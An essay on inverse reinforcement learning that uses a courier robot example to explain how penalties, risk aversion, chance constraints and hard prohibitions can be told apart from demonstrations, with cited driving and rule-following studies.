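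But the threshold depends on the environment. At $p=0.05$ and $g=1$, B takes the detour and its threshold is 0. An observer might build a copy of B that minimizes expected losses above 0. The detour never produces such losses, so the copy has no reason to leave it, however large $g$ becomes, but B switches to the shortcut once $g$ is above 5.

A copy made from other trips errs in the opposite direction. At $g=6$, B takes the shortcut and its threshold is $-6$. If $g$ falls to 1, every possible outcome on either route is worse than $-6$, so the penalty applies to all of them equally. The copy becomes risk-neutral with a loss of 10 per harm. It takes the shortcut because the gain of 1 exceeds the expected loss of 0.5 from harm, while B would go back to the detour.

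### When earlier losses change the next choice

If an agent's threshold applies to the total loss over a longer task, earlier outcomes affect its later choices. Suppose B works a shift of two trips and minimizes the CVaR of the total loss. The first trip has a 5% chance of a breakdown, which causes a loss of 20, and otherwise causes no loss. The second trip offers the usual choice at $p=0.05$ and $g=1$.

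The worst tenth of shifts then consists of the 5% with a breakdown and another 5% without one. After a breakdown, the shift is in the worst tenth whatever happens next, so B weighs the outcomes of the second trip by their true probabilities. The shortcut gains 1 and adds 0.5 in expected harm, so B takes it. After a good first trip, a harm would move the shift into the worst tenth, so B takes the detour. This plan has a CVaR of 9.75, compared with 10 for always taking the detour and 14 for always taking the shortcut. The utility functions that Lazzati and Metelli use also depend on the total reward, so they can make choices depend on the past in the same way.

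The courier with an adjustable penalty in the previous section also responded to its history, but to the risks it had taken, so it became more careful after a shortcut even if no one was hurt. B responds to results and becomes bolder after a bad one, even if its own choices did not contribute to that result.

B could instead reassess its risk after the first trip. By then the 20 units are lost whichever route it takes, so they don't affect the comparison and B takes the detour as usual. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* models people this way, with a nested risk measure $\rho_0\big(Z_1+\rho_1(Z_2)\big)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the losses at each stage, $\rho_1$ assesses the second stage once the first is known, and $\rho_0$ assesses the whole task at the start. This form keeps the agent's assessments consistent over time. *Coherent Multiperiod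 Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) gives the arrival of information along the way as one reason why risk over several periods raises new questions. Two agents with the same $k$ and $\alpha$ can therefore behave identically on single trips but differently over a shift, if only one of them reassesses its risk between trips.

### Risk aversion or pessimism

B's detours also look like those of a courier that simply overestimates the danger. The reason is a theorem about coherent risk measures, the family that includes CVaR. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for such measures:

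- If one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a certain amount to a loss adds the same amount to its risk.
- Doubling a loss doubles its risk.
- The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

When there are finitely many outcomes, a risk measure has all four properties exactly when it can be written as

$$\rho(L)=\max_{q\in Q}\,\mathbb{E}_q[L],$$

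where $Q$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over those outcomes. The agent evaluates each plan as though the distribution in $Q$ that is worst for that plan were true. For CVaR, $Q$ contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it really is.

B can therefore multiply the chance of harm by up to ten. At $p=0.05$, the worst distribution in its set has a 50% chance of harm, so the shortcut's expected loss is $0.5\times10-1=4$, the same CVaR as before. At $p=0.1$ or more, B acts as if harm were certain. On the courier's two routes, B behaves exactly like a risk-neutral agent that also counts a harm as 10 but overestimates its probability tenfold, capped at certainty. Agent A reaches the same threshold by using the true probability and counting a harm as 100, since $0.05\times100=0.5\times10$.

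The difference matters if you want to change the behavior. Accurate accident statistics would lead a pessimistic courier to take the shortcut whenever $g$ is above $10p$, but they would have no effect on B, which already knows $p$.

An observer can tell the pessimist from B by offering a bet that rewards the courier if the feared event happens. Suppose a harm occurs only if a pedestrian is standing at a blind corner, which happens on 5% of trips. Before setting out, the courier can choose either 1 unit for certain or a bet that yields 10 units if someone is at the corner. The pessimist believes the chance of a pedestrian is 50%, so it expects 5 units from the bet and accepts it. B takes the certain unit, because the worst distribution for the bet is one in which nobody is at the corner. B therefore appears to believe a pedestrian is likely when that would make its outcome worse, and unlikely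 when that would make its outcome better.

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues use Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem to make a related point in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People offered $10 for drawing red overwhelmingly prefer the first urn, as though they thought the second had fewer red balls. They still prefer the first urn when the $10 is for drawing black, as though the second had fewer black balls. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but a set of beliefs does. Someone who thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, and assumes the worst each time, values a draw from it at $3 in both cases and a draw from the first urn at $5.

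Economists call this ambiguity aversion, because the probabilities are unknown. The same formula covers B, which knows the probabilities but overweights the bad outcomes. A fitted set $Q$ alone cannot show whether the demonstrator was unsure of the probabilities or knew them and disliked the risk.

When the costs are also unknown, the agent's choices depend on the cost weights and probabilities only through their products. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* describes an approximate way to separate them. The probabilities sum to 1, and the weights can be scaled to sum to 1, so in a table of the products, the row sums give one set of numbers and the column sums give the other. In a simulated example with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones. But the method needs every product, and they can't all be inferred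 from the courier's choices. The harm cost is zero on a safe trip, so the product of the harm's weight and the probability of a safe trip never affects which route the courier chooses.

### From a limit on CVaR to a limit on probability

An agent can also use CVaR as a constraint, maximizing its expected reward while keeping the CVaR of some loss below a limit. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, argues that modelers should treat objectives and constraints alike, because a modeler can always convert one into the other. For example, minimizing a risk is the same as finding the lowest limit on that risk that some available plan meets.

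A CVaR limit guarantees that a chance constraint is met, since CVaR is never below VaR. If the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes is at most zero, then the probability of a loss above zero is at most 1%.

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the match can be exact. The CVaR of $V$ over the worst tenth of outcomes is $10p$ for $p$ up to 0.1. Limiting it to 0.1 therefore limits $p$ to 0.01, which is agent C's rule. A limit of 0.5 over the worst 2% of outcomes gives the same rule, because only the product of the limit and the share of outcomes matters. A limit of zero allows no chance of harm, which is agent D's rule.

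A CVaR limit can also reproduce B. Suppose a courier maximizes expected reward but must keep the CVaR of its total loss, $10V-R$, at or below zero over the worst tenth of outcomes. It may take the shortcut only if $g$ is at least $10\min(p/0.1,\,1)$, which is B's rule except at exact ties. A CVaR limit gives B's behavior if extra reward can offset harm inside the limited quantity, and C's if it can't.

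When harms vary in size, a CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint it guarantees. Suppose a courier should pass pedestrians at a distance of at least 1 meter, and define the shortfall as 1 meter minus the actual distance. On one street, the courier passes at 0.5 meters on 0.5% of trips and at 1.2 meters on the rest. A 1% chance constraint allows this street. But half of the worst 1% of trips have a shortfall of 0.5 and the other half have a shortfall of $-0.2$, which average 0.15, so a CVaR limit of zero rules the street out. If the courier passed at 2 meters on the other trips, the average would be $-0.25$ and the street would satisfy both rules. If a courier refuses the street in the first case even though it offers more reward, that is evidence against a 1% chance constraint.

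### Constraints that act like a utility function

A designer may care about losses at many levels and require the courier to do no worse than some benchmark at each of them. Let $Y$ be the benchmark's loss. The requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)^+\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-t)^+\big]\quad\text{for every } t.$$

This is second-order stochastic dominance, stated for losses. With finitely many thresholds $t_i$, the Lagrangian method from the previous section puts a price $\lambda_i$ on each requirement. A risk-neutral agent that minimizes its expected loss under the constraint then behaves like one that minimizes $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(L)]$ without it, where

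$$\varphi(\ell)=\ell+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(\ell-t_i)^+.$$

Each multiplier adds weight to losses beyond its threshold, so $\varphi$ gets steeper as losses grow. A risk-averse agent's utility likewise falls faster as losses grow. Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński showed more generally that, under suitable conditions, the multipliers of a dominance constraint over a continuous range of thresholds define a concave utility function. A constrained risk-neutral agent can therefore behave the same way as an unconstrained agent that maximizes expected utility.

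The benchmark can be the courier's alley from the previous section, which has 0.4 extra reward and a 1% chance of harm. A harm again counts as 10, and the shortcut has $p=0.05$ and $g=1$. A risk-neutral courier without constraints takes the shortcut, because its expected loss is $-0.5$, compared with $-0.3$ for the alley and 0 for the detour. The dominance constraint rules out the shortcut, because its expected loss above zero is 0.45, compared with 0.096 for the alley. It also rules out the detour, because its expected loss is higher than the alley's, so the constrained courier takes the alley.

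An unconstrained courier that counts every unit of loss above zero twice also takes the alley. It picks the route with the lowest score, and its scores are $-0.05$ for the shortcut, $-0.204$ for the alley and 0 for the detour. If the shortcut's extra reward rises to 2, the shortcut's score falls to $-1.1$ and this courier switches to it. The constrained courier stays in the alley, because the shortcut's expected loss above zero is still 0.4, which exceeds its limit.

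### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Two driving studies fitted the worst-case model to people. In the first, from 2017, Majumdar and colleagues had ten participants use a joystick to steer a simulated car behind a lead car that made one of five maneuvers, picked at random, every two seconds. A bar on the screen showed a higher score for following more closely, and the researchers warned of "significant penalties" for passing the lead car. For each driver, they inferred cost weights and a set of distributions $Q$ from one minute of driving and then predicted another minute.

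Their basic algorithm starts with all possible distributions over the leader's maneuvers. Each demonstration rules out some of them, and the rest form an outer estimate of $Q$. The algorithm cannot restore a distribution once it is ruled out, so it would label a driver risk-averse even if the driver became risk-neutral halfway through.

The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten drivers, with up to 30% less error. For one of the other two, its error was about twice the risk-neutral model's (11.6 against 5.6), and the inferred set covered almost every possible distribution.

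*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* reports the second study, which also had ten participants but used a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The leader chose among four maneuvers every 1.5 seconds. This time the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22%. The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. In the set inferred for this driver, the probability that the leader would brake ranged from roughly 50% to 85%, although the true probability was 30%.

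These results are good evidence that the risk-neutral model was wrong for the more cautious drivers, but much weaker evidence about why those drivers were cautious. The only alternative in either study was a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities, which the researchers never told the drivers. In the first study, the leader dropped back with a probability of 2.5%, so a practice minute with 30 maneuvers would include fewer than one such event on average. The driver who acted as if braking had a chance of 50% to 85% may have judged the risk correctly and given it extra weight, or may just have expected more braking. Neither study fitted a risk-neutral model with each driver's own probabilities, which would have been a fairer comparison.

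The second study provides some evidence against a simple penalty. Its risk-neutral model could adjust how much it penalized closeness, and it still predicted the cautious driver less well, even though the two models had inferred similar cost weights. But the cost terms all changed gradually with distance, speed and similar quantities. None was a fixed penalty for a collision, like agent A's penalty for a harm, so a large fixed penalty could still explain the driver's behavior.

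Neither study fitted a model of a driver who limits the chance of a collision, or of one who refuses any known chance of it. This omission is important because of the instructions participants received. The first study imposed a penalty by telling participants they would lose points for passing the leader, but the second imposed a constraint by telling them to follow as closely as possible while avoiding any collision. A driver who took the second instruction literally would always leave enough room to stop if the leader braked, and would also stay well back and slow down early. The researchers published the data from the second study, so others could fit a model of a constrained driver to the training minute and compare its predictions on the test minute.

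## What a finite set of demonstrations can rule out

For each driver in the second study, the researchers had one minute of driving to fit, during which the lead car made about 40 maneuvers. A driver who gets through all 40 without a collision may be refusing any chance of one. But a driver with a 7% chance of a collision at each maneuver would also get through all 40 without one about one time in twenty. This ambiguity comes from the sample size, so unlike the ties in the previous sections, it shrinks with more demonstrations.

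### The limit after n clean trips

Suppose each trip has the same chance $q$ of a violation and the trips are independent. The probability of $n$ trips without a violation is then $(1-q)^n$. If the observer rejects every rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, the highest rate left is

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.00$. After 100 clean trips this 95% upper limit is 2.95%. It takes 299 clean trips to rule out a rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended $3/n$ to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples above 30. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same bound to learned control policies at 90% confidence, where about 45 episodes without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5%.

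The bound fails if the trips share a hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies how many failed attempts at a dangerous task would show that an AI agent is unlikely to complete it. It gives an example in which one hidden variable determines the outcome of every attempt, so a limit on the average success rate of single attempts does not limit the risk of a series in the expected way. A courier might likewise cause harm only on wet days. If all 299 clean trips took place in one dry week, the observer has learned very little about how the courier behaves in the rain.

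The bound also fails if someone has removed the trips with violations. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, followed common practice in ICRL benchmarks by running a trained expert and keeping only the trajectories without violations. This filtering leaves a clean record whatever the violation rate was, even for a courier that took the 5% shortcut every day.

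### Prohibition or unused allowance

A courier with exactly a 1% chance of causing harm on each trip has a clean record after $n$ trips with probability $0.99^n$, whereas a courier that never causes harm is certain to have one. The likelihood ratio in favor of the prohibition is therefore $0.99^{-n}$, which is about 2.7 after 100 clean trips and 20 after 300.

But an agent with a 1% limit does not have to use all of it. The table shows the same ratio for four agents with this limit.

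| How much of the 1% allowance the agent uses | 100 clean trips | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.7 | 20 | over a trillion |
| Unknown, any rate from 0 to 1% equally likely | 1.6 | 3.2 | 30 |
| A tenth of it | 1.1 | 1.35 | 20 |
| None of it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agent C is in the last row as long as its only risky option is the 5% shortcut, so clean trips alone never distinguish it from agent D. The $3/n$ bound limits how often the agent causes harm on these trips, but not how much harm it would accept on others.

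The prohibition is easier to support with clean trials because it predicts a rate of exactly zero. Separating two positive rates takes more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 458 clean trials are needed for ten-to-one evidence that a harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. Equally strong evidence for a rate of zero over 1% would take 230. At lower rates clean trials are even weaker evidence, and 520 of them favor 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

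An observer who can see the courier's route as well as the outcome needs far fewer trips. Under the policy-wide limit of 1% from earlier, the courier takes the 5% shortcut on 20% of trips. Ruling that out from outcomes alone takes 299 harmless trips, but 14 trips without a shortcut are enough if the observer sees the route, since $0.8^{14}$ is below 0.05.

The observer also has to combine the likelihood ratio with prior beliefs. If the observer initially considers a prohibition and full use of the allowance equally likely, 300 clean trips raise the probability of a prohibition to 95%. If the observer initially gives the prohibition a probability of 1 in 20, the same trips raise it to only 52%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) face this problem when they assess the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its operating environment, and they treat the prior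 as the hard part. A prior that spreads smoothly over all rates gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, so an observer who starts with such a prior can never conclude that the courier has a prohibition.

A neutral-sounding prior does not avoid the difficulty, because different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice when an event has not yet happened (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, 2022). After 299 trips without a violation, a uniform prior gives an expected violation rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17%.

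### What each refusal proves

If the observer and the courier both know $g$ and $p$, and the courier makes no mistakes, each choice gives a definite inequality. For example, a penalized courier that declines an extra $g$ at harm probability $p$ must have a penalty of at least $g/p$.

| Explanation | If the courier declines | If the courier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty $\lambda$ per harm | $\lambda\ge g/p$ | $\lambda<g/p$ |
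| CVaR with loss $k$ and worst share $\alpha$ | $k\min(p/\alpha,1)\ge g$ | $k\min(p/\alpha,1)<g$ |
| Chance constraint with limit $\delta$ | $\delta<p$ | $\delta\ge p$ |
| Hard prohibition | Consistent | Refuted if $p>0$ |

Suppose a courier declines 1 unit of reward at a 5% chance of harm, then 0.5 units at 1%, then 2 units at 20%. The first refusal implies a penalty of at least 20, and the second raises this bound to 50. The third implies only a penalty of at least 10, so it doesn't raise the bound, even though it involved the most reward and the highest chance of harm. The bound is the largest $g/p$ among the refusals, so repeating a refusal at the same numbers doesn't change it.

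A large enough finite penalty can explain any finite set of refusals, so refusals can never establish a prohibition, though experiments that vary $g$ and $p$ can make the required penalty implausibly large. A single acceptance refutes a prohibition. If the courier next accepts 0.2 units at a 0.1% chance of harm, its penalty must be below 200, any limit on the chance of harm must be at least 0.1%, and it has no prohibition. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) describes the same asymmetry for any universal hypothesis, where successes raise its probability gradually but a single failure sends its Bayes factor to zero.

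The acceptance must be deliberate, however, because even agent D will take a dangerous route if it believes the route is safe.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

A single violation could be a slip by a courier who follows a prohibition, bad luck on a trip whose risk was within the courier's limit, or a trade-off the courier was willing to make. How strongly the violation counts against a prohibition depends on how often the observer thinks slips occur.

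Suppose a courier causes one harm in 300 trips. A courier that uses its full 1% allowance produces exactly one harm with probability 0.15. A courier under a prohibition that slips and causes harm once in 500 trips produces this record with probability 0.33, so the record still favors the prohibition by 2.2 to 1. If slips cause harm only once in 10,000 trips, the probability is 0.03 and the record favors the allowance by 5 to 1. Kaur similarly finds that, when comparing two positive rates, one harm can be evidence for the safer rate, because the riskier rate would be expected to produce more.

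The circumstances of the violation can help explain it. A courier that weighs harm against gain should cause harm mainly when $g$ is large relative to $p$, and a courier with a limit should cause it only when $p$ is small. Slips may depend little on $g$ or $p$. But these patterns would show only over many violations, and the record here contains one.

Another approach is to state in advance how large a mistake the demonstrator might make. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assigns each demonstrator a bound $\varepsilon$ on how far it falls short of the best achievable reward, and keeps every reward function consistent with that bound. For a penalized courier that declines $g$ at $p$, the inequality becomes $\lambda\ge(g-\varepsilon)/p$. Declining 1 unit at 5% then implies a penalty of at least 16 if $\varepsilon=0.2$, but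 implies nothing about the penalty if $\varepsilon=1$.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. The set is guaranteed to contain the true reward only if the declared bounds are large enough, which the analyst has to judge. Such bounds can't account for violations of a prohibition, because no finite loss of reward corresponds to breaking one. To allow for accidental violations, the observer has to assume a rate at which they occur.

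### The most likely ban

Scobee and Sastry turn refusals into bans through a model of noisy choice. The demonstrator follows a path $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its known reward. A set of bans $C$ removes some paths and makes the others more likely. For $N$ demonstrations that all obey $C$,

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal D}\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

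where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over the paths that remain. If any demonstration breaks a ban in $C$, the probability is zero. The rewards of the demonstrated paths are fixed, so the most likely set of bans is the one that removes the most probable paths without removing a demonstrated one.

On the courier's street, the detour earns 0 and the shortcut 1. A courier that has no ban and doesn't mind harm takes the detour 27% of the time, while a courier with a ban always takes it, so three detours in a row favor the ban by 51 to 1. They favor the ban by only 1.06 to 1 over the earlier noisy courier with a penalty of 100 per harm, which takes the detour on 98.2% of trips. The method reports a ban because it assumes a known reward with no penalty for harm and allows only bans as explanations.

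The method needs further restrictions even to choose among bans. Scobee and Sastry note that, with no limit on the candidates, the best solution bans everything the demonstrator wasn't observed doing. They therefore add bans on single states, actions or features one at a time, and stop when another ban no longer brings the predicted paths closer to the observed ones by more than a threshold set by the analyst.

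In their test on a 9-by-9 grid, the method produced more false bans when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With under 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted paths matched the data closely but many of the bans were false, so a good fit did not guarantee the right constraints. They also tracked 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method found the obstacle's center but missed some of its cells, and it banned three cells where there was no obstacle.

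### What "risk tolerance" means in the stochastic version

The formula above is exact only when each action's result is certain. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend it to random transitions and replace bans on states with chance constraints. For each dangerous state $x$, the demonstrator may take only actions whose chance of leading to $x$ at the next step is at most $\psi(x)$, which they call the demonstrator's risk tolerance. Setting $\psi(x)$ to 0 bans any action that could lead to $x$ at the next step, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint.

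A lower cap excludes more actions, so it never makes the demonstrations less likely unless it excludes an action the demonstrator took. The method therefore always picks the lowest cap that the demonstrations allow. This is the highest one-step risk the demonstrator was seen to take, raised if necessary so that some action is always available. The estimated tolerance therefore reflects only observed risks, and the demonstrator might have accepted higher ones.

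If the courier always takes the detour, the method estimates its tolerance as 0, although any limit below 5% would explain the detours equally well. The rule for choosing among these limits therefore misclassifies agent C as agent D. At $g=6$, agent A takes the 5% shortcut, and the method gives it a tolerance of 5% although A has no limit. The cap also applies to each step rather than the whole trip, so an agent that stays within a 1% cap at each of 20 steps can have an 18% chance of harm overall.

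McPherson and colleagues simulated 100 demonstrations on a grid to test whether the algorithm could locate the constraints. They did not test whether it could infer the levels of risk, and fixed the cap at 0.25 for every true and candidate state constraint. The algorithm's first five choices were correct, but its sixth was a false constraint at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The paper leaves risk-sensitive demonstrators such as agent B to future work.

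For someone building a robot, a strict estimate of the constraint may be the right choice when data is limited. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues let the user set a confidence level, and their algorithm aims to learn a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. In a simulated walker at 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. The reward rose with more demonstrations because the learned constraint could be looser.

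That confidence applies only if the demonstrator avoids danger because of a constraint. Even then, the software may not clearly distinguish a prohibition from a small allowance. The network's outputs never reach exactly 0 or 1, so practitioners usually set the cost limit slightly above zero even for a hard constraint.

### Learning from safe data alone

Many ICRL methods explore during training or use a second set of possibly unsafe trajectories. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) tries to avoid both by using only demonstrations that obey the constraint. The method first learns a model of how the robot moves, then trains a constraint on two kinds of evidence.

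Evidence of a constraint can come from the demonstrations or from simulated alternatives. If a small change in the expert's controls would have raised its reward, a constraint must have prevented that change. To simulate alternatives, the algorithm perturbs the expert's actions over 24 steps and predicts the result with its learned model. It treats any alternative that would earn more than the expert's own actions as a violation.

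A lemma in the paper justifies the second step. If the expert is globally optimal under a hard constraint, and the model and the estimate of later rewards are exact, then any alternative that earns more must violate the constraint somewhere. The courier's shortcut earns 1 more than the detour, so the lemma implies that the shortcut is forbidden. This is correct for agent D, but agent A doesn't meet the lemma's assumption because its true objective includes a penalty that the observer's reward leaves out.

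On five simulated robots, at least 92% of the alternatives the algorithm selected contained a violation, and policies trained with the learned constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those from an earlier offline method. These are strong results for finding a hard constraint that exists, but the benchmarks imposed one on every expert, so they could not test what the method would do with an expert that accepts harm in exchange for enough reward.

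The same experiments show how much the learned constraint depends on the training objective. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of transitions in a separate dataset that each learned constraint would allow. For one four-legged robot, the true constraint allows 77%. From the same demonstrations, training on the simulated alternatives alone produced a constraint that allowed none, training on the optimality conditions alone produced one that allowed 99%, and the full method produced one that allowed 68%.

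*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes another method that learns from safe demonstrations without observing costs. Its objective balances caution against trajectories that earn more reward but may include unsafe steps, so here too the demonstrations only partly determine what the method learns.

Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited safe data. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided, which is larger than the set of failures itself. A courier robot that slows down well before a crossing may seem to have a rule against speed there, when its only rule is against hitting people and it slows early because its brakes are weak. A robot with the same rule and better brakes could slow down later.

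### Checking whether a preference broke the tie

Suppose the courier chooses without error and has only declined 1 unit at 5%. Every penalty of 20 or more fits. An algorithm that selects the smallest penalty that fits will return 20. One that starts with all penalties from 0 to 1,000 equally likely and averages those that fit will return 510. At $g=6$, a courier with a penalty of 20 takes the shortcut and one with a penalty of 510 does not. Either algorithm may return its estimate without indicating that the data supplied only the lower bound.

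A preference for few rules has the same effect. If the shortcut passes both a school crossing and a narrow gate, a ban on either explains the detours. An algorithm that looks for the smallest set of bans will report one of the two, and its choice may depend on the order of the candidates. Kim and colleagues describe a similar problem with rewards, where a solver can break ties in favor of a reward that doesn't distinguish good behavior from bad.

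A quick test is to refit with a different prior, threshold or regularization strength. If the answer changes but the fit hardly does, the data did not determine it. This test can miss a tie between different kinds of explanation, because every refit may still produce a ban. The observer should also fit a rival explanation, such as a penalty, with the same noise model and the same flexibility. If the demonstrations show only detours, a large enough penalty will fit practically as well as the ban.

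The observer can use simulation to estimate how often the constraint learner would infer a ban that doesn't exist. To do this, the observer generates demonstrations from the fitted rival and runs the learner on them. If the rival is the noisy courier with a penalty of 100, 58% of simulated sets of 30 trips contain no shortcut, and the learner wrongly infers a ban from each of those sets. With 100 trips per set, it makes this error on 16% of sets.

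## Changing the stakes and the chance of harm

All four couriers take the detour when the shortcut offers 1 extra unit and a 5% chance of harm, so repeating this trip won't tell them apart. But changing either number affects their choices differently. An observer who controls both can fix the chance of harm, raise the extra reward until the courier takes the shortcut, and then do the same at other chances of harm. This produces a curve showing the extra reward needed at each chance of harm.

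### The price of the shortcut

Each courier takes the shortcut when $g$ is above the number in its column.

| Chance of harm | A, penalized reward | B, risk-averse | C, chance constraint | D, hard prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | never |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | never | never |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | never | never |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | never | never |
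| 100% | 100 | 10 | never | never |

A's curve rises in a straight line until harm is certain. B's curve follows the same line up to a 10% chance of harm, then stays flat. C's curve is zero up to a 1% chance of harm, and beyond that no reward is enough. D accepts only when the chance of harm is zero.

In the bottom row, harm is certain, so there is no risk to be averse to and the threshold equals the loss $k$ that the courier assigns to a harm, which is 100 for A and 10 for B. Low-risk trips alone can't show this difference, because at low $p$ the slope of the curve gives only the ratio $k/\alpha$, which is 100 for both. Dividing B's loss of 10 by its slope of 100 gives its worst share, $\alpha$, of 10%.

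Few observers can trace the whole curve, but for these four couriers three trips are enough.

| Trip | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.05$, $g=8$ | Shortcut | Shortcut | Detour | Detour |
| $p=0.005$, $g=0.2$ | Detour | Detour | Shortcut | Detour |
| $p=0.5$, $g=20$ | Detour | Shortcut | Detour | Detour |

At a 5% chance of harm, A and B both need more than 5 units, so they accept an offer of 8. C and D refuse because 5% is above the chance of harm they allow, and they would also refuse 8,000 units.

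A 0.5% chance of harm is within C's limit, so C takes the shortcut for a fifth of a unit. A and B would need more than half a unit to take it. C can therefore seem stricter or more reckless than A and B, depending on which trip the observer sees. D refuses because 0.5% is still a known chance of harm.

At a 50% chance of harm, the risk-averse courier B accepts a gamble that the risk-neutral courier A refuses, because B counts a harm as only 10 and A counts it as 100. A expects to lose 50 and gain 20. B judges the shortcut by its worst tenth of trips. This gives rare harms ten times their normal weight, but once 10% of trips end in harm, further harms don't change B's evaluation. With $g=20$, even a trip that ends in harm leaves B 10 units better off than the detour, so no degree of risk aversion could make it refuse.

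This trip works because B's worst share is small. In general, a CVaR agent and a penalized agent with the same slope $\lambda$ disagree only when $p$ is above $\alpha$ and $g$ is between $\lambda\alpha$ and $\lambda p$. If a courier looks at the worst half of outcomes, a trip can separate the two only when harm is more likely than not, which is a good reason to ask about such trips rather than stage them.

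### Making the harm worse

The observer can also change how bad the harm is while keeping its probability the same. If the shortcut offers 0.8 units at a 0.5% chance of harm, A, B and C take it and D does not. If the robot then carries a heavier load, so that a collision does twice as much damage, the thresholds for A and B rise from 0.5 to 1 and both switch to the detour. C stays on the shortcut because its limit applies only to the probability of harm, and D still refuses the shortcut.

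C's indifference to severity depends on what it counts as a violation. If its limit covers only injuries that need a hospital, light collisions don't count, but with the heavier load every collision could. On a street with a 5% chance of a collision, C would then switch from the shortcut to the detour, just as a penalized courier might. Raising the damage further would distinguish the two. The penalized courier's threshold would keep rising in proportion to the damage, while C would already refuse the shortcut whatever the reward.

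### When the shortcut is harmless

If $p$ is zero, all four couriers take the shortcut for any gain. A courier that still refuses must have a rule about the shortcut itself. D's rule bans the outcome of hitting someone, while Scobee and Sastry's state-action bans can ban an act regardless of its consequences. The two kinds of ban produce the same detours as long as pedestrians use the street. If the city closes the street to pedestrians for a night, a courier with D's rule drives through, but a courier banned from the street still takes the detour.

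A copy with the wrong kind of ban can be too cautious or not cautious enough. If the original bans the outcome but the copy bans only the street, the copy wastes time avoiding the street when it is empty, and may drive down another street that is just as dangerous.

Many people follow a rule even when breaking it would harm nobody. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, gave online participants 20 money units, which fell by one per second while they moved a circle across the screen. The stated rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Nobody enforced it, and participants earned more by ignoring it. Among the 2,762 people who first had to answer questions about the payoffs, 57.8% waited. Across the experiment, participants who followed the rule gave up about half of what they could have earned.

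Not all of these people treated the rule as an unconditional ban. In a follow-up, participants decided what they would do at each of five levels of disapproval from others. Only 19% followed the rule at every level, while 29% always broke it. Most of the rest based their decisions on what other people thought.

Even the unconditional followers might break the rule if obeying it cost them enough. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) used a similar task in which obeying cost \$1.20 out of a possible \$2. About 64% of the 977 participants complied, with little difference between rules set by ChatGPT and rules set by another participant. The cost was the same for everyone, so someone who would break the rule for \$5 and someone who would never break it both count as compliant.

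*Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) addresses the economists' view that people weigh the consequences of breaking a norm as they would those of any other choice. According to UniDistance Suisse's summary of the project, *Normen als Verpflichtungen*, compliance was high whether the norm demanded generosity or selfishness, which supports the view that people treat legal norms as obligations. The result makes it less likely that people comply only because they like what the norm achieves. But it would also fit people who give a fixed weight to avoiding any norm violation, so distinguishing an obligation from a fixed weight still requires changing the stakes.

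The purpose of a rule also seems to matter. Grund and Monschau (2025), in *Facing Inflated Rules*, studied a game in which a group benefits if its contributions reach a threshold. People obeyed a rule less when it required more than the threshold, though some still followed it. Someone with a pure act ban would follow the inflated rule just as strictly, while someone who cared only about the outcome would ignore the excess. Overall, the participants fell between these extremes.

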